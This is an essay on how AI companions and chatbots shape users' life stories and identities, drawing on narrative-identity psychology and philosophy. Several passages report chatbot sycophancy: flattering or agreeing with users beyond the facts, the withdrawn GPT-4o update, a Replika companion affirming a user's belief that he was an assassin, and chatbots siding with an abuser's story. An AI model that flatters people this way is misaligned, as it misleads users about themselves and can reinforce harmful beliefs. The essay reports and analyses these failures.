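# AI companions as co-authors of users' life stories and identities

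## Life stories, self-authorship and AI companions

An AI companion is a conversational system with which a person has an ongoing personal relationship. It usually has a persona and some memory of earlier conversations. General chatbots such as ChatGPT can play much the same role, because people who use them for help with a spreadsheet also talk to them about a divorce or a stalled career. In those conversations, users go over their past, describe what sort of person they are and decide what to do next. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s that people form an identity largely by telling stories about their lives, to themselves and to others, but almost all of their research concerns human listeners.

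A 36-year-old man might tell a chatbot that he has left a chemistry degree, then a steady job at a printing firm, and last spring a city he liked, and ask whether the pattern of his life makes sense. The chatbot could reply that he leaves whenever things get difficult, or that he leaves once he has stopped learning. He has given so few facts that both explanations fit, but the first is a reason to stay in his present job and the second is a reason to resign. The chatbot could instead ask what he thinks connects the three departures, if anything does.

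Suppose he accepts one of the explanations and repeats it to his sister, and later to a new partner. He now treats it as something he knows about his life. The chatbot has acted as a co-author, which is anyone or anything whose responses change which events a person tells, how the person interprets them, or what they plan next. Parents, friends and therapists are co-authors all the time, so influence alone is not alarming. The harder questions are how much of the interpreting he did himself, and whether he could still reject the explanation if it turned out to be wrong.

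### Actor, agent and author

McAdams and McLean (2013), in *Narrative Identity*, define narrative identity as a person's internalized and evolving life story, which reconstructs the past and imagines the future to give life some unity and purpose. The story is selective, and a person can change how they tell the same events because they have a new goal or have seen how a listener reacted.

In Dan McAdams's model of the self, this story is the last of three layers to develop. *The Psychological Self as Actor, Agent, and Author* describes them in order. The self begins as a social actor with traits and roles, such as a shy child or a big sister. Noba's *Self and Identity*, a teaching module on the same model, dates the actor to about age two. By the end of childhood, the self is also a motivated agent, with goals, values and plans. In adolescence and early adulthood, it also becomes an autobiographical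 author and starts to explain how this actor came to have those goals. The man in the example may be quiet and reliable at work (actor) and may want a workshop of his own (agent). As an author, he tries to explain how someone who gave up chemistry came to want a workshop, and his question to the chatbot is part of that effort.

The author's main tool is autobiographical reasoning, the thinking that connects past events to each other and to who one is now. Lind (2021), in *ICD-11 Personality Disorder*, explains that this reasoning gives a life story four kinds of coherence:

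- **Temporal:** a listener can tell what happened when.
- **Cultural:** the story takes in the events that people in that culture expect of a life, such as getting a job or having children.
- **Causal:** the story explains how events led to one another, and how they changed the person or kept them the same.
- **Thematic:** some thread runs through the whole.

Children manage temporal and cultural coherence earlier than causal and thematic coherence, which begin to appear only in mid to late adolescence. The man is asking for the causal and thematic kinds. Software can produce a cause and a theme from three facts in a few seconds, so a coherent life story does not show that the person telling it did the reflecting.

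### One episode, two tellings

Here is the man's departure from university, in two versions.

> In my third year I failed the organic chemistry exam twice. I took a summer job at a printer's to cover the rent and found I was good with the machines. By autumn I had decided to stay. Failing got me out of something I was mostly doing for my father.

> I liked chemistry, and people in my year used to come to me for help. Then in the third year I failed the organic exam twice, and after that I couldn't see the point of any of it. I took a job at a printer's because the rent was due, and stayed because I had nothing else.

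The first is a redemption sequence, in which a bad event leads to a good outcome. The second is a contamination sequence, in which something good turns bad and the bad part spoils what came before it. They also differ in agency, the degree to which the teller can affect their own life. Only one version presents staying as his decision. Both versions can be true, so a co-author could move him from one to the other without saying anything false, just by asking about the machines and never about the friends.

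Researchers collect material like this with the Life Story Interview, a conversation of about two hours in which people narrate important scenes from their lives and what they expect of the future. Coders then score the transcripts. *Narratives About COVID Challenges in Mexican American Couples* gives a typical set of scales. Agency and communion (the theme of love, friendship and belonging) are each scored from −2 to 2. Meaning-making is scored from 0, when the teller draws no lesson, to 3, when the teller reaches an insight. On the agency scale, the first telling above would probably earn a 1 or a 2 and the second a negative score, though two careful readers might disagree by a point.

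The scores predict well-being and add some information to ordinary personality measures. Lind, Ture and colleagues (2024), in *Narrative Identity, Traits, and Trajectories of Depression and Well-Being*, followed 157 adults in late midlife for nine years. Each year the participants reported their well-being and symptoms of depression and wrote about their greatest current challenge, producing 1,211 accounts. Agency and communion in those accounts tracked both outcomes over time, beyond what traits such as extraversion and neuroticism explained. *The Incremental Validity of Narrative Identity in Predicting Well-Being* (2016), a review of the field, reached a similar conclusion for narrative measures in general.

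Coherence, the quality that fluent software supplies most easily, has one of the less reliable links to well-being. *Narrative Coherence of Turning Point Memories* reports no positive association between the coherence of such memories and psychological well-being, and cites other studies that found no association or a negative one. In *Narrative Coherence and Identity*, coherence had no significant relation to overall well-being, though it was associated with more personal growth and fewer symptoms of anxiety.

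It is also unclear whether people feel better because they tell redemptive stories or tell redemptive stories because they feel better. McAdams and McLean treat the question as unsettled, but they point to two studies that fit the first explanation. In one, final-year high-school students who found positive meaning in a difficult turning point had higher well-being than classmates who did not, even after the researchers controlled for well-being three years earlier. In the other, the psychologist Jonathan Adler had psychotherapy patients write short accounts of their treatment, session by session. Their accounts became more agentic before their mental health improved. *The development of narrative identity in the psychodynamic treatment* reports that the sample was 47 adults and that the accounts did not become more coherent, possibly because the patients were writing about the present rather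 than looking back over their lives.

A chatbot can easily tell the man that he took charge of his life at the printer's, but being told this may not have the same effect as concluding it himself. Adler's therapy study cannot settle the question, because its patients wrote their own accounts.

The cheerful version of a story is not always the one to aim for. According to McAdams and McLean, people who come out of bad experiences stronger first explore the experience in depth, thinking hard about what it felt like and how it came about, and then commit themselves to a positive resolution. Exploring is associated with personal growth, and the resolution with happiness. If that is right, a reply that goes straight to the positive side skips the step that helps people mature. Exploring is not always valuable, though. Boys in early adolescence who made more meaning of their memories tended to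 report lower well-being.

The preference for redemption stories is also culturally specific. *A Comparison of Turning-Point Memories Among US and UK Emerging Adults* calls redemption a master narrative, a template that a culture values and makes readily available, and notes that most of the research comes from the United States, where this template is especially strong. *Narrating the Generative Life* describes the full story that highly generative American adults, those most concerned with the good of future generations, tend to tell. The protagonist has an early advantage, notices the suffering of others, forms clear moral convictions, repeatedly turns bad events into good outcomes and goes on to pursue goals that benefit society. This story is presumably very common in the text from which language models learn, so a model could impose it on people whose lives do not fit it.

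### Self-authorship

All these codes describe the text of a story. If a friend gave the man a version full of agency and insight, he could recite it to an interviewer and score well. The codes don't measure self-authorship, which means having and using the capacity to define one's own beliefs, identity and relationships from an internal standpoint.

The idea of self-authorship comes from Robert Kegan, a developmental psychologist at Harvard. His book *In Over Our Heads* (1994) describes changes in how adults organize experience. A person with a "socialized mind" takes their values and self-image from family, friends or an institution, and cannot easily step back from them. When those people disapprove, the person feels judged for who they are. Someone with a "self-authoring mind" still hears the disapproval but can weigh it against their own standards. In Kegan's terms, expectations the person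 was once "subject" to have become an "object" they can look at.

Marcia Baxter Magolda, who studies college students' development, provided empirical evidence for the idea. In 1986 she began interviewing a group of students at Miami University in Ohio, and she continued with many of them into middle age. In their early accounts, they mostly followed other people's formulas for success. Many then reached a crossroads where the formulas stopped working, and only some time later began to trust what she called an internal voice. She traced the change through what they believed, who they thought they were and how they dealt with other people. Her work is descriptive and the original group came from a single university, so people elsewhere may not follow the same timetable.

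Self-authorship does not require solitude, and Baxter Magolda thought that good teachers and partners encourage it, chiefly by leaving decisions with the learner. The man who asks a chatbot about his life does not give up self-authorship by asking. He may compare its answer with what he remembers and find that it fits two of his departures but not the third. Or he may accept the answer because it sounds wise. A transcript of the chat would often look the same in both cases, which is a persistent difficulty for research on this subject.

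The psychologist James Marcia's *Development and Validation of Ego-Identity Status* (1966) began a more measurable tradition. Marcia interviewed male college students about their occupation, religion and politics, and assessed whether they had seriously considered alternatives and whether they had settled on something in each area. Psychologists now call these exploration and commitment, and combine them into four identity statuses. A person who has explored and then committed has reached achievement. Exploration without commitment is moratorium, commitment without exploration is foreclosure, and the absence of both is diffusion. Marcia's standard example of foreclosure was a son who adopts his parents' plans wholesale. Someone who adopts a chatbot's first suggestion about his character could end up in something like foreclosure, while someone who asks it for new versions of himself every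 night could stay in moratorium for years.

Narrative research on identity overlaps with research on exploration and commitment, but the two don't measure the same thing. *Adolescents’ Identity Formation* notes that narrative researchers take a broader view of a healthy identity, since they also count features associated with higher well-being, such as agency.

### People who do not live in stories

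The philosopher Galen Strawson denies the assumption made so far that everyone has a life story, or ought to. In his 2004 essay *Against Narrativity*, he rejects both a psychological thesis, that people ordinarily experience their lives as a narrative, and an ethical thesis, that a good life requires them to. His main evidence against the first is his own experience. He remembers his past and knows it belongs to the human being he is, but he reports "absolutely no sense of my life as a narrative with form". He calls people like this Episodic, meaning that when they think of themselves as an inner self, they do not feel that this self was there in the distant past or will be there in the distant future. He calls people who do feel this Diachronic.

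Strawson disputes the ethical thesis, arguing that the past can shape people even if they never tell it as a story. Musicians improve through practice sessions they never recall, and he thinks moral development can work the same way. He also argues that storytelling does harm. Citing the neuroscience of the time, he says that each conscious recall alters a memory, so the more people retell their lives, the further they drift from the truth about themselves.

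That last step is weaker than it looks, because an alteration can be a correction. Strawson himself allows that someone may revise their view of the past by seeing it more clearly. Philosophers have also objected to the rest of the argument. Taylor (2024), in *Spectator to One's Own Life*, objects that it relies on one man's self-report, and holds that a life with no felt connection over time would probably be psychologically fragmented and would certainly lack integrity. Lukić (2024) thinks Strawson shows some limits of the narrative view without offering a valid alternative. Taylor's claim about integrity seems too strong, since Strawson can point to Montaigne, who was a famously loyal friend despite having, by his own account, a dreadful memory.

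McAdams (2021), who studies narrative identity himself, concedes in *The Episodic Man* that some people may have no narrative identity at all. He reached this view while writing a psychological biography of Donald Trump, whom he judged to have little or none. A reading of one public figure from a distance is weak evidence, but McAdams also describes an interview study from his own laboratory. More than 150 midlife adults told their life stories, and over nine in ten felt better afterwards. The researchers compared the ten people who most clearly did not with the ten whose mood rose most, and the biggest difference was in autobiographical reasoning. Those who felt no better rarely did any, even when the interviewer asked them to. Some grew frustrated and said that the event meant nothing.

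Ten transcripts are a small sample, and disliking an interview is not the same as living episodically. Still, Strawson's objection to the universal claim stands. He also warns that nobody needs a therapist to forge a satisfying narrative for them in order to live well, and the same applies to a chatbot. For some users, the honest answer to "does the pattern of my life make sense?" may be that there is no particular pattern and nothing has gone wrong.

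### Why a companion replies as it does

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a relationship, or a cast of characters to have one with. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer help with tasks, though most can remember a user and play a character on request. People who download a companion app are usually looking for company, so findings about them may not hold for people who drift into personal conversations with an assistant. Such drift is common. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classed 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. ChatGPT handled roughly 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, with young adults heavily represented, so about 340 million a week were of this kind. The figure is probably higher now.

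Both kinds of product run on a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. The model takes in the conversation so far, calculates which words are likely to come next, adds one and repeats. When the man lists three departures and asks for a pattern, the most likely continuation is a description of one. Unless he has said more in the past, the model has no other information about him to check that pattern against.

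A persona comes from instructions that the developer places before the conversation, where the user normally does not see them, and often from extra training on sample dialogue. Persistent memory works similarly, in that the system saves notes about the user and inserts some of them into the text the model receives later. Suppose the system saves the note "tends to leave when bored" in March, based on one guess that the user perhaps half accepted. In June, the model receives the note as background fact, without the original uncertainty, and it affects the advice about his new job.

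Finally, developers train chatbots to win people's approval. After the initial training, they ask people to compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. They train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its replies score well. This makes chatbots far more useful, but it also rewards telling people what they like to hear. The result can be sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts support. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. In data on human preferences, they also found that people were more likely to prefer a reply when it matched the user's views. Those assistants are long out of date, but developers still train on human approval.

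Sycophancy is harder to spot in a conversation about someone's life story than in one about geography, because a tester can't look up the right answer. Agreement can also be unkind. If the man says he has always been a quitter, a sycophantic reply may confirm it. Companies can also misjudge the balance for many users at once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It had also seen cases in which the memory feature made the problem worse.

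## How human listeners shape a life story

The man who left chemistry will have told his parents, his friends and his sister about it long before he told a chatbot, and their reactions will have affected how he tells it now. The chatbot is one more co-author, and knowing what the human ones do makes it easier to judge what kind of co-author it is. Most of the experimental evidence comes from two lines of research, one in which psychologists distract a listener and observe the effect on the speaker, and another in which they coach parents in talking to small children about the past.

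### Attentive and distracted listeners

Listeners long had little place in theories of language use. Bavelas and colleagues (2000), in *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, attributed this partly to the habit of treating written text as the model for all language, since a writer's audience exists only in the writer's head. In two experiments with 63 pairs of strangers, they asked one person in each pair to tell the other about a close call, such as a near-accident. Some listeners also had a task that distracted them from the story, such as pressing a hidden button whenever the narrator used a word beginning with "t".

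Distracted listeners responded less, and they gave especially few responses tied to a particular moment in the story, such as wincing when a car skids. Their narrators told the stories less well, particularly at the end. Some repeated the ending or explained why an obvious danger had been dangerous.

Monisha Pasupathi, a psychologist at the University of Utah, used similar methods to study how people talk about their own experiences, usually to a friend. *The Development of Narrative Identity in Late Adolescence and Emergent Adulthood* (Pasupathi and Hoyt, 2009) reports three studies with 220 participants. Those who talked to responsive friends said more about what their everyday experiences meant. Older participants included more facts. So a friend who listens well can affect how someone interprets their own experiences, even without offering an interpretation.

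It is less clear whether the effect of a listener's attention lasts. In a 2010 experiment, Pasupathi and Hoyt had people play a computer game and then describe it to a friend. Those with distracted friends remembered less of the game later. Grysman, Baime and Cantor (2023), in *Listeners' Effects on Autobiographical Memory for Recent Events*, studied conversations closer to ordinary life. In video calls between 128 pairs of friends, one friend described a recent negative experience while the other was randomly assigned to be attentive or distracted. Speakers with attentive friends recalled more during the call, but about four weeks later they recalled no more than the other speakers. The attentive listeners did remember more of what they had heard than the distracted ones.

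The difference may be due to the kind of event. People think over a bad experience and tell several friends about it, so one poor listener has little effect. Few people think about a laboratory computer game again. Neither experiment shows what happens when the same listener hears about someone's day every evening for a year, which is closer to how people use a companion.

Attentive listeners often show interest and affirm the speaker's view of themselves at the same time. In a research plan listed in Grantome, a database of US grants, researchers proposed to separate the two. They expected interest to improve memory and affirmation to keep people's views of themselves stable. *Inattentive Listening Undermines Self-Verification in Personal Storytelling* (Pasupathi and Rich, 2005) reports a test of this kind with 100 pairs of same-sex friends, and a second study with 60 pairs. Speakers described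 a recent experience to a friend who was attentive, distracted or, in the first study only, disagreeable. Distracted friends, but not disagreeable ones, tended to weaken the speaker's sense that an activity had interested them or, in the second study, that an event was typical for them.

This counts against the idea that people need agreement to hold on to a view of themselves. An attentive friend who disagrees may do less harm than a distracted one who nods along. But the views in question were minor, and a friend who disputes someone's account of why their marriage ended could well have more effect.

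In five studies with a total of 1,225 participants, speakers struggled to tell attentive listeners from inattentive ones. This need not contradict the earlier experiments, because counting words distracts a listener much more than ordinary mind-wandering does. A speaker's sense of being heard is therefore poor evidence that the listener was paying attention, and the same caution applies when users report that a chatbot listens well.

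Retelling a story may change it, no matter who is listening. Otenen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Potentially Therapeutic Effects of Telling and Retelling Meaningful Life Stories*, asked people to write down a meaningful memory and retell it an average of three and a half days later. In the 229 memories they analyzed, both positive and negative emotions were weaker the second time. They suggest that retelling is therapeutic, but they had no comparison group that waited without retelling, so the passage of time could explain the result. They also analyzed each emotion only in stories where it scored above that story's average, and high scores tend to fall on a second measurement anyway. Retelling alone could still have an effect, so a study of AI listeners needs a comparison group that retells the story without one.

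### Parents who reminisce with children

Children learn to talk about the past mainly by doing it with adults. A mother might ask her son, "What did we see at the beach?" When he says "a crab", she replies, "Yes, it was a big one. What did it do when Dad picked it up?" In this style, which psychologists call highly elaborative, the mother asks open questions, adds new information and confirms what the child has said. *Autonomy Support in Low-Income Mothers' Reminiscing* (Leyva et al., 2008) describes a low-elaborative style in which the mother mostly asks closed questions that contain less information, confirms fewer of the child's answers and adds less to them.

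Children of highly elaborative parents recount their experiences in more detail and more coherently. Two meta-analyses support this, the larger covering 38 studies and 1,733 participants. But correlations cannot show that the parents' style is the cause, since a talkative child may prompt a parent to elaborate more.

To test for cause, Elaine Reese and Rhiannon Newcombe of the University of Otago in New Zealand began a randomized trial in 1999. According to its entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry, *Growing Memories* (2019), 115 mothers took part with their 19-month-old children. Researchers visited the mothers in the training group for about 15 minutes when the children were 21, 25 and 29 months old. They taught them to:

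- talk about one-time events
- ask open questions
- praise the child's responses
- follow the child's interests
- rephrase a question with new information if the child did not answer.

Mothers in the control group had as many visits and could discuss their child's language development, but they received no training in reminiscing.

Reese told the Otago Daily Times in *Conversation Counts for Kids* that the children of trained mothers remembered more details and told more complex stories when talking with their mothers. The training had the strongest effects on children who were more self-aware at the start. At three and a half, these children also gave the most accurate and detailed accounts to a researcher who, unlike their mothers, had not been at the events and could not fill in the gaps.

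The researchers kept following the families for two decades. At age 11, when 76 families took part, children in the training group told more coherent stories about low points in their lives. Mitchell (2021), in *Narrative Identity and Wellbeing in Mid-Adolescence*, found that at 15 they showed more causal coherence and reported fewer emotional symptoms than the control group. When Sean Marshall and Reese followed up 94 participants at 21, the training group again showed more causal coherence, and had higher self-esteem and fewer symptoms of depression.

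These are large claims for about 45 minutes of coaching, but they are not absurd. The trained mothers were still more elaborative years later, so their children probably had a better co-author throughout childhood. However, the researchers registered the trial only in 2019, twenty years after the first families joined. The registration lists many outcomes, including emotional problems, depression, life satisfaction and self-esteem, and with about a hundred participants, a few of the differences could easily be due to chance. The finding on causal coherence is more convincing than the rest because it appeared at both 15 and 21.

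Mitchell also tested whether the more coherent stories explained the lower emotional symptoms, and found that they did not. The trial is therefore poor support for the idea that an AI companion could improve someone's mental health just by making their story more coherent. Perhaps the training improved the relationship between mother and child, or made it easier to talk about feelings. Reese's team hopes to study the mechanism later in the participants' adulthood, according to the University of Otago's announcement of the age-21 results.

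In a trial with other families, whose children were three and a half to five years old, trained mothers and their children were still talking more elaboratively six months afterwards, although only 44 of the 80 mothers completed the study. *The Benefits of Reminiscing With Young Children*, a review, also describes gains in language and socioemotional skills, including among children who have experienced poverty or maltreatment.

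When a mother asks her child about a past event, she supplies much of the story herself at first. According to *Teaching Elaborative Reminiscing to Support Autobiographical Memory and Relationships*, which adapts this way of reminiscing for aged care, children take part in conversations they could not manage alone and eventually internalize the skills. This much help is compatible with self-authorship because the child ends up needing less of it. Researchers could apply the same test to adults who use chatbots by checking whether they get better at reasoning about their past without the chatbot.

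Cultures differ in how much they value this way of talking. In *Maternal Reminiscing and Autobiographical Memory Features of Mother–Child Dyads*, Wu, He and Jobson compared 55 Chinese mother–child pairs in Guangzhou with 48 Australian pairs in Melbourne. The Australian mothers were more elaborative and supportive, and their children gave more elaborate memories. Families may talk about the past for different reasons, so this difference doesn't show that the Chinese mothers were worse at it.

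### Master narratives

Listeners also bring expectations about how a life should go. Kate McLean and Moin Syed's *Personal, Master, and Alternative Narratives* (2015) is the main account of how these expectations, which it calls master narratives, affect identity. A master narrative can concern the whole course of a life (finish school, find work, marry, have children), the shape a story should take (redemption is the usual American example) or a particular kind of event. McLean and Syed say master narratives are useful because they give people a ready way to understand themselves and be understood. But these narratives are also everywhere, hard to change, and largely invisible to people whose lives fit them. People whose lives do not fit feel pressure to conform, and may have to build what McLean and Syed call an alternative narrative.

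Much of the pressure comes through ordinary conversation. A woman who married at 28 and had two children rarely has to explain why. If she had no children, people would ask, and "I never much wanted any" might lead to more questions until she gave a reason they recognized. Someone with a chronic illness that is not improving faces similar pressure to tell a story of redemption, since listeners keep looking for what the illness has taught her. She can offer a lesson she doesn't believe in or stop telling the story.

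Experimental evidence suggests that audiences reward the expected plot. In *Redemptive Stories and Those Who Tell Them Are Preferred in the U.S.* (McLean et al., 2020), Americans read accounts of traumatic events. They preferred the redemptive accounts and thought better of the people who told them. Reading a stranger's account differs from listening to a friend, but a speaker who often met this reaction would have good reason to tell redemptive stories.

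Master narratives may also influence which events people choose to tell. Otenen and colleagues had raters compare each memory with the life script, a standard list of life milestones. They found that 23% of the meaningful memories fell outside it, compared with 42% of autobiographical stories from another group, whom researchers had asked for something happy or sad. This does not show that culture makes people treat milestones as meaningful, because having a child or losing a parent would probably matter a great deal without any script.

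People who get a poor reception from one audience can look for another. Gay men and women built the coming-out story largely by telling it to each other, at a time when most families did not want to hear it. That story has since become fairly standard, and it may not fit a man who never had a dramatic moment of disclosure. If many people tell their stories to the same few chatbots, they could lose some of this variety among listeners, even if each chatbot is more tolerant than the average relative.

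### What a good listener supplies

Listening is only part of what close friends and relatives do for one another. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, apply a standard definition of a close relationship, in which two people influence each other strongly, often, in diverse ways and over a long time. They conclude that conversations with chatbots can be frequent, varied and long-lasting, and can change how users feel and behave. The chatbots they reviewed had limited memory, a weakness they expected technology to overcome soon. They consider the greatest difference to be that the influence is mostly one-way. A user can change a chatbot's replies, but the chatbot has no tangible needs, so the user never has to negotiate with it or give anything up for it.

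Their analysis and the research on listeners suggest five things to look for in a co-author. Few people supply all five, and a tired friend may supply none, so the fair comparison for a chatbot is with the listeners a person actually has.

- Attention: the listener responds to what the person has just said, as the undistracted strangers did when they winced at the right moment. General encouragement is not enough.
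- Questions: the listener asks open questions, follows the teller's interests and leaves most of the interpreting to the teller.
- Outside knowledge of the teller: the man's sister may remember that he was looking for a way out of chemistry a year before he failed the exam. A listener who knows only what he has said cannot correct him like this.
- Disagreement: the listener is willing to say that an interpretation seems wrong, and goes on listening afterwards.
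- A stake in the outcome: if the man resigns because of a mistaken theory about himself, his sister may have to lend him the rent. That gives her a reason to care whether the theory is true, though she may also want him to stay in his job because she likes having him nearby.

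## Philosophical accounts of AI as a co-author

Few philosophers think anyone writes their life story alone. Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish moral philosopher, argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that people are at most co-authors of their own narratives, and sometimes not even that. He meant the lives people live as well as the stories they tell afterwards. He thought people can live whatever story they please only in fantasy. Everyone enters a stage they did not design, among other people with dramas of their own, and each drama limits what can happen in the others. The man who left chemistry had a father who cared about the degree, a landlord who wanted the rent, and a printer who happened to need help that summer.

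So a chatbot's share in someone's story is not a loss in itself. Anyone who objects to it has to explain what is wrong with this co-author or with how people treat it. *Authors, Narrators, and Autonomous Agents* (Westlund, 2023) offers a standard for judging how people treat it. She argues that people construct themselves as authors, and take responsibility for what they construct, by interpreting their lives as narratives, and that they don't do this alone. On this view, the man may take his explanation from anybody, as long as he can answer for it. If his sister objects that he wasn't bored in the last city, he has to defend the explanation with reasons other than the chatbot's apparent confidence.

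### From notebook to chatbot

In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, Osler (2025) describes in detail what is particular about a chatbot. She builds on the philosopher Richard Heersmink, who starts from the idea that self-narratives are made from autobiographical memories. People keep many of those memories partly outside their heads, in photographs, diaries, souvenirs and other people. When a woman looks at a picture of a party and remembers who was sulking in the kitchen, she needs both the picture and her brain to remember it. Heersmink concludes that her self-narrative also lies partly outside her. The extent depends on how easily she can reach the object, how personal it is, how little thought it takes to use, and how much it changes her remembering.

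Regina Fabry, another philosopher who studies self-narration, objects to treating memories as building blocks that exist before the story, because people reshape their memories as they tell them. If she is right, external memory matters even more, since whatever prompts people to tell a story can also change the memory.

Osler cites the philosopher Anna Bortolan, who thinks that digital records can help someone hold on to a sense of who they are during depression. A mood tracker might show, for instance, that earlier episodes ended after a few weeks. But a person who had been depressed for years, and had kept every diary entry, might find it harder to begin a life story in which they are content. External memory also gives power to whoever runs it. Robert Clowes imagines a man with early Alzheimer's, Cloud-Otto, who relies on an app to remember his favourite places in New York. The company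 changes its subscription terms without his noticing, and the free version starts to recommend popular tourist spots instead.

A chatbot with persistent memory has the same advantages and weaknesses, but it also replies. Osler describes it as a "quasi-other". Most users do not believe that it is conscious, yet they address it as "you" and feel that it has a personality and a relationship with them. She imagines telling Claude about an uncomfortable conversation at work. If the reply calls her brave, it gives her an evaluation she might never have reached herself, and she may well repeat it the next time she tells the story. Writing in a diary also helps people work out what they think, but the evaluations they record there are their own.

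Osler thinks this could benefit some people. People may start to lose their sense of who they are when nobody acknowledges their account of themselves, and a chatbot might help them feel recognized. But she also worries about hidden norms, deference and control.

Chatbots' replies reflect many judgments about which lives are normal, even though chatbots seem non-judgmental. Some of these judgments come from the personas that developers design and some from prejudices in the training text. Osler fears that the replies will nudge users from marginalized groups towards a more conventional story. Her evidence is indirect, since she relies on Safiya Noble's work on search engines and a study of stereotypes in language models, neither of which examined people talking about their own lives.

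Relatives and therapists have norms too. If the man has an aunt who thinks people should stay where they are, he knows this and can discount her advice. He will find a chatbot's norms harder to discount if he thinks it is neutral.

### Deference and control

Osler takes her worry about deference from Eleanor Byrne, who introduced the term narrative deference. People show narrative deference when they give someone else more authority than themselves over the account of an experience central to their own story. In Byrne's main examples, the person's memory is damaged or missing. A woman who has seizures relies on her partner to tell her how she behaves before them and what her feelings at the time meant. A young man whose father assaulted him in early childhood asks his mother what happened and how it affected his character.

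Byrne thinks that deferring can help people make sense of experiences that otherwise feel alien. It also requires little trust. The young man may resent his mother and still defer to her, as long as he trusts her account more than his own. But her own trauma may strongly shape her account. She might blame all his faults on his father's influence, and he would have little basis for disputing this.

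Osler concedes that a chatbot cannot tell people about events they have forgotten. They might still defer to its interpretations, because it resembles a person who listens and also seems like an impartial machine with vast knowledge. This deference is harder to justify than the kind Byrne describes, because the woman's partner was present for the seizures, while a chatbot has observed nothing of the man's life. Its training data, however large, doesn't show why he left the printing firm.

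The worry about control is that users can get a chatbot to confirm almost any story. They choose what to disclose, rephrase a question until they like the answer, and build on that answer in the next message. The chatbot's agreement then looks like someone else's view of them. Osler does not require self-narratives to be completely accurate, but she thinks something has gone wrong when a cruel person believes they are self-sacrificing. Her most serious example is Jaswant Singh Chail, whose Replika companion affirmed his belief that he was a trained assassin.

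A user may defer to the AI and give up their own account, or have so much control that they never have to give it up. The risk depends mostly on what the user brings to the conversation. If the man asks an open question about the three jobs he left, with no theory and little confidence in his own judgment, he is likely to defer. If he is already convinced that jealous managers drove him out each time, and mentions only the facts that fit, his account is likely to go unchallenged.

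Cases where a self-description comes partly from the user and partly from the chatbot may be common, and they are hard to notice. For example, a user hints that he gets bored easily, and the chatbot turns the hint into a confident paragraph about a restless mind. If he accepts the paragraph as an independent opinion, he is deferring to an expanded version of his own guess.

This matters for design because a chatbot that challenged its users more would help the man with the theory about jealous managers, but it could harm someone who trusts themselves too little and might abandon a correct account under mild pressure. Asking more questions is probably safer for both, although questions also steer people.

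Friends and therapists pose the same dangers. Friends flatter, and a psychoanalyst and a cognitive behavioural therapist would probably teach the man two different ways of describing his departures, either of which he might take as simply true. Still, therapists train to notice when a client is merely agreeing with them, and friends often know some of the other people in the story. A diary gives its writer even more control than a chatbot does, since nobody objects to anything in it, but it does not look like a second opinion. Osler's worry about control therefore holds up better when chatbots are compared with diaries than when they are compared with indulgent friends.

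### Listeners who mean harm

All these comparisons assume that the human listener means well. Fabry complains that philosophers of self-narration have nearly always assumed this, and she describes the opposite case, which she calls narrative gaslighting. In it, someone undermines a person's confidence in their ability to give an account of their own past. It takes three forms, which often occur together:

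- The gaslighter attacks the person's memory, for instance by insisting that an event never happened.
- The gaslighter denies that the person understands how the events fit together or what they meant, even if the person remembers them correctly.
- The gaslighter denies that a word such as "assault" applies to what happened, or that the person understands the word at all.

One of Fabry's cases comes from a sociological study of domestic violence. A woman named Susan phoned the police after her boyfriend assaulted her. As she tried to tell them what had happened, he put on a concerned voice, told her she knew he had done nothing, and asked whether she was blanking out.

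For someone in Susan's position, a chatbot that takes her account seriously may be the best listener available. Osler's discussion of human co-authors supports this, since she notes that families can keep bringing up a person's childhood mistakes and malicious partners can discourage any story of independence. An agreeable chatbot could give Susan enough confidence to speak to a doctor or a lawyer.

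However, her boyfriend can use a chatbot too. He will describe an unstable girlfriend who makes things up, and the chatbot will tend to agree with him as well. It cannot check which of them is lying, so its support may encourage Susan but is very weak evidence.

On Fabry's account, a chatbot could not itself be a gaslighter because gaslighting is intentional, though philosophers disagree about whether it must be. Osler extends the term to devices. A phone that sets selected photographs to sentimental music can make an abusive relationship look loving, and the owner may begin to doubt her own memory of it. This could affect her life story in a similar way to intentional gaslighting, even though nobody has tried to deceive her.

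### Companions and self-image

Muriel Leuenberger, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, writes specifically about companions in *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. Her subject is the self-conception, the picture a person has of themselves, and she stresses how much of it comes from other people's reactions. Someone whose jokes get laughs comes to think of herself as funny. A companion reacts as well, and in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, a summary of the article for general readers, Leuenberger describes what can go wrong:

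- Companions rarely respond to cruelty with anger or rejection, so a user may not recognize their own behaviour as cruel.
- A companion has only what the user chooses to share. It cannot observe the user's actions or ask anyone else about them, so it is poorly suited to correcting self-deception.
- The relationship asks for no commitment or vulnerability, and these are part of what makes a relationship, and an identity that rests partly on it, worth having.
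- It requires no empathy from the user, who may carry the habit into relationships with people.
- A company owns the companion and can change it or shut it down. Some Replika users described changes to their companion's personality as heartbreaking.
- Other people often look down on such relationships, so the user has a part of their identity that they feel ashamed of.

The article also mentions incoherence between belief and experience, presumably that of someone who believes their companion is software but experiences it as a friend.

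Leuenberger sees opportunities in the same features. Because the conversation is always about the user, it can prompt introspection, much as a diary does. Users can tell an AI companion about experiences that are embarrassing, shocking or too repetitive for a human listener. The companion's affirmation may make them more confident. They can also try out an idealized version of themselves, a completely different persona, or behaviour that would be wrong towards a person, without anyone judging them or coming to harm.

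She thinks that companions can help uncover self-deception but are bad at correcting it. These claims are compatible. If the man says in one conversation that he left the printing firm out of boredom, and in another that he left after a quarrel, a companion with memory can point out the mismatch. But it cannot remind him that he cried for a week after the chemistry exam, because he has never mentioned it, though his sister remembers it well.

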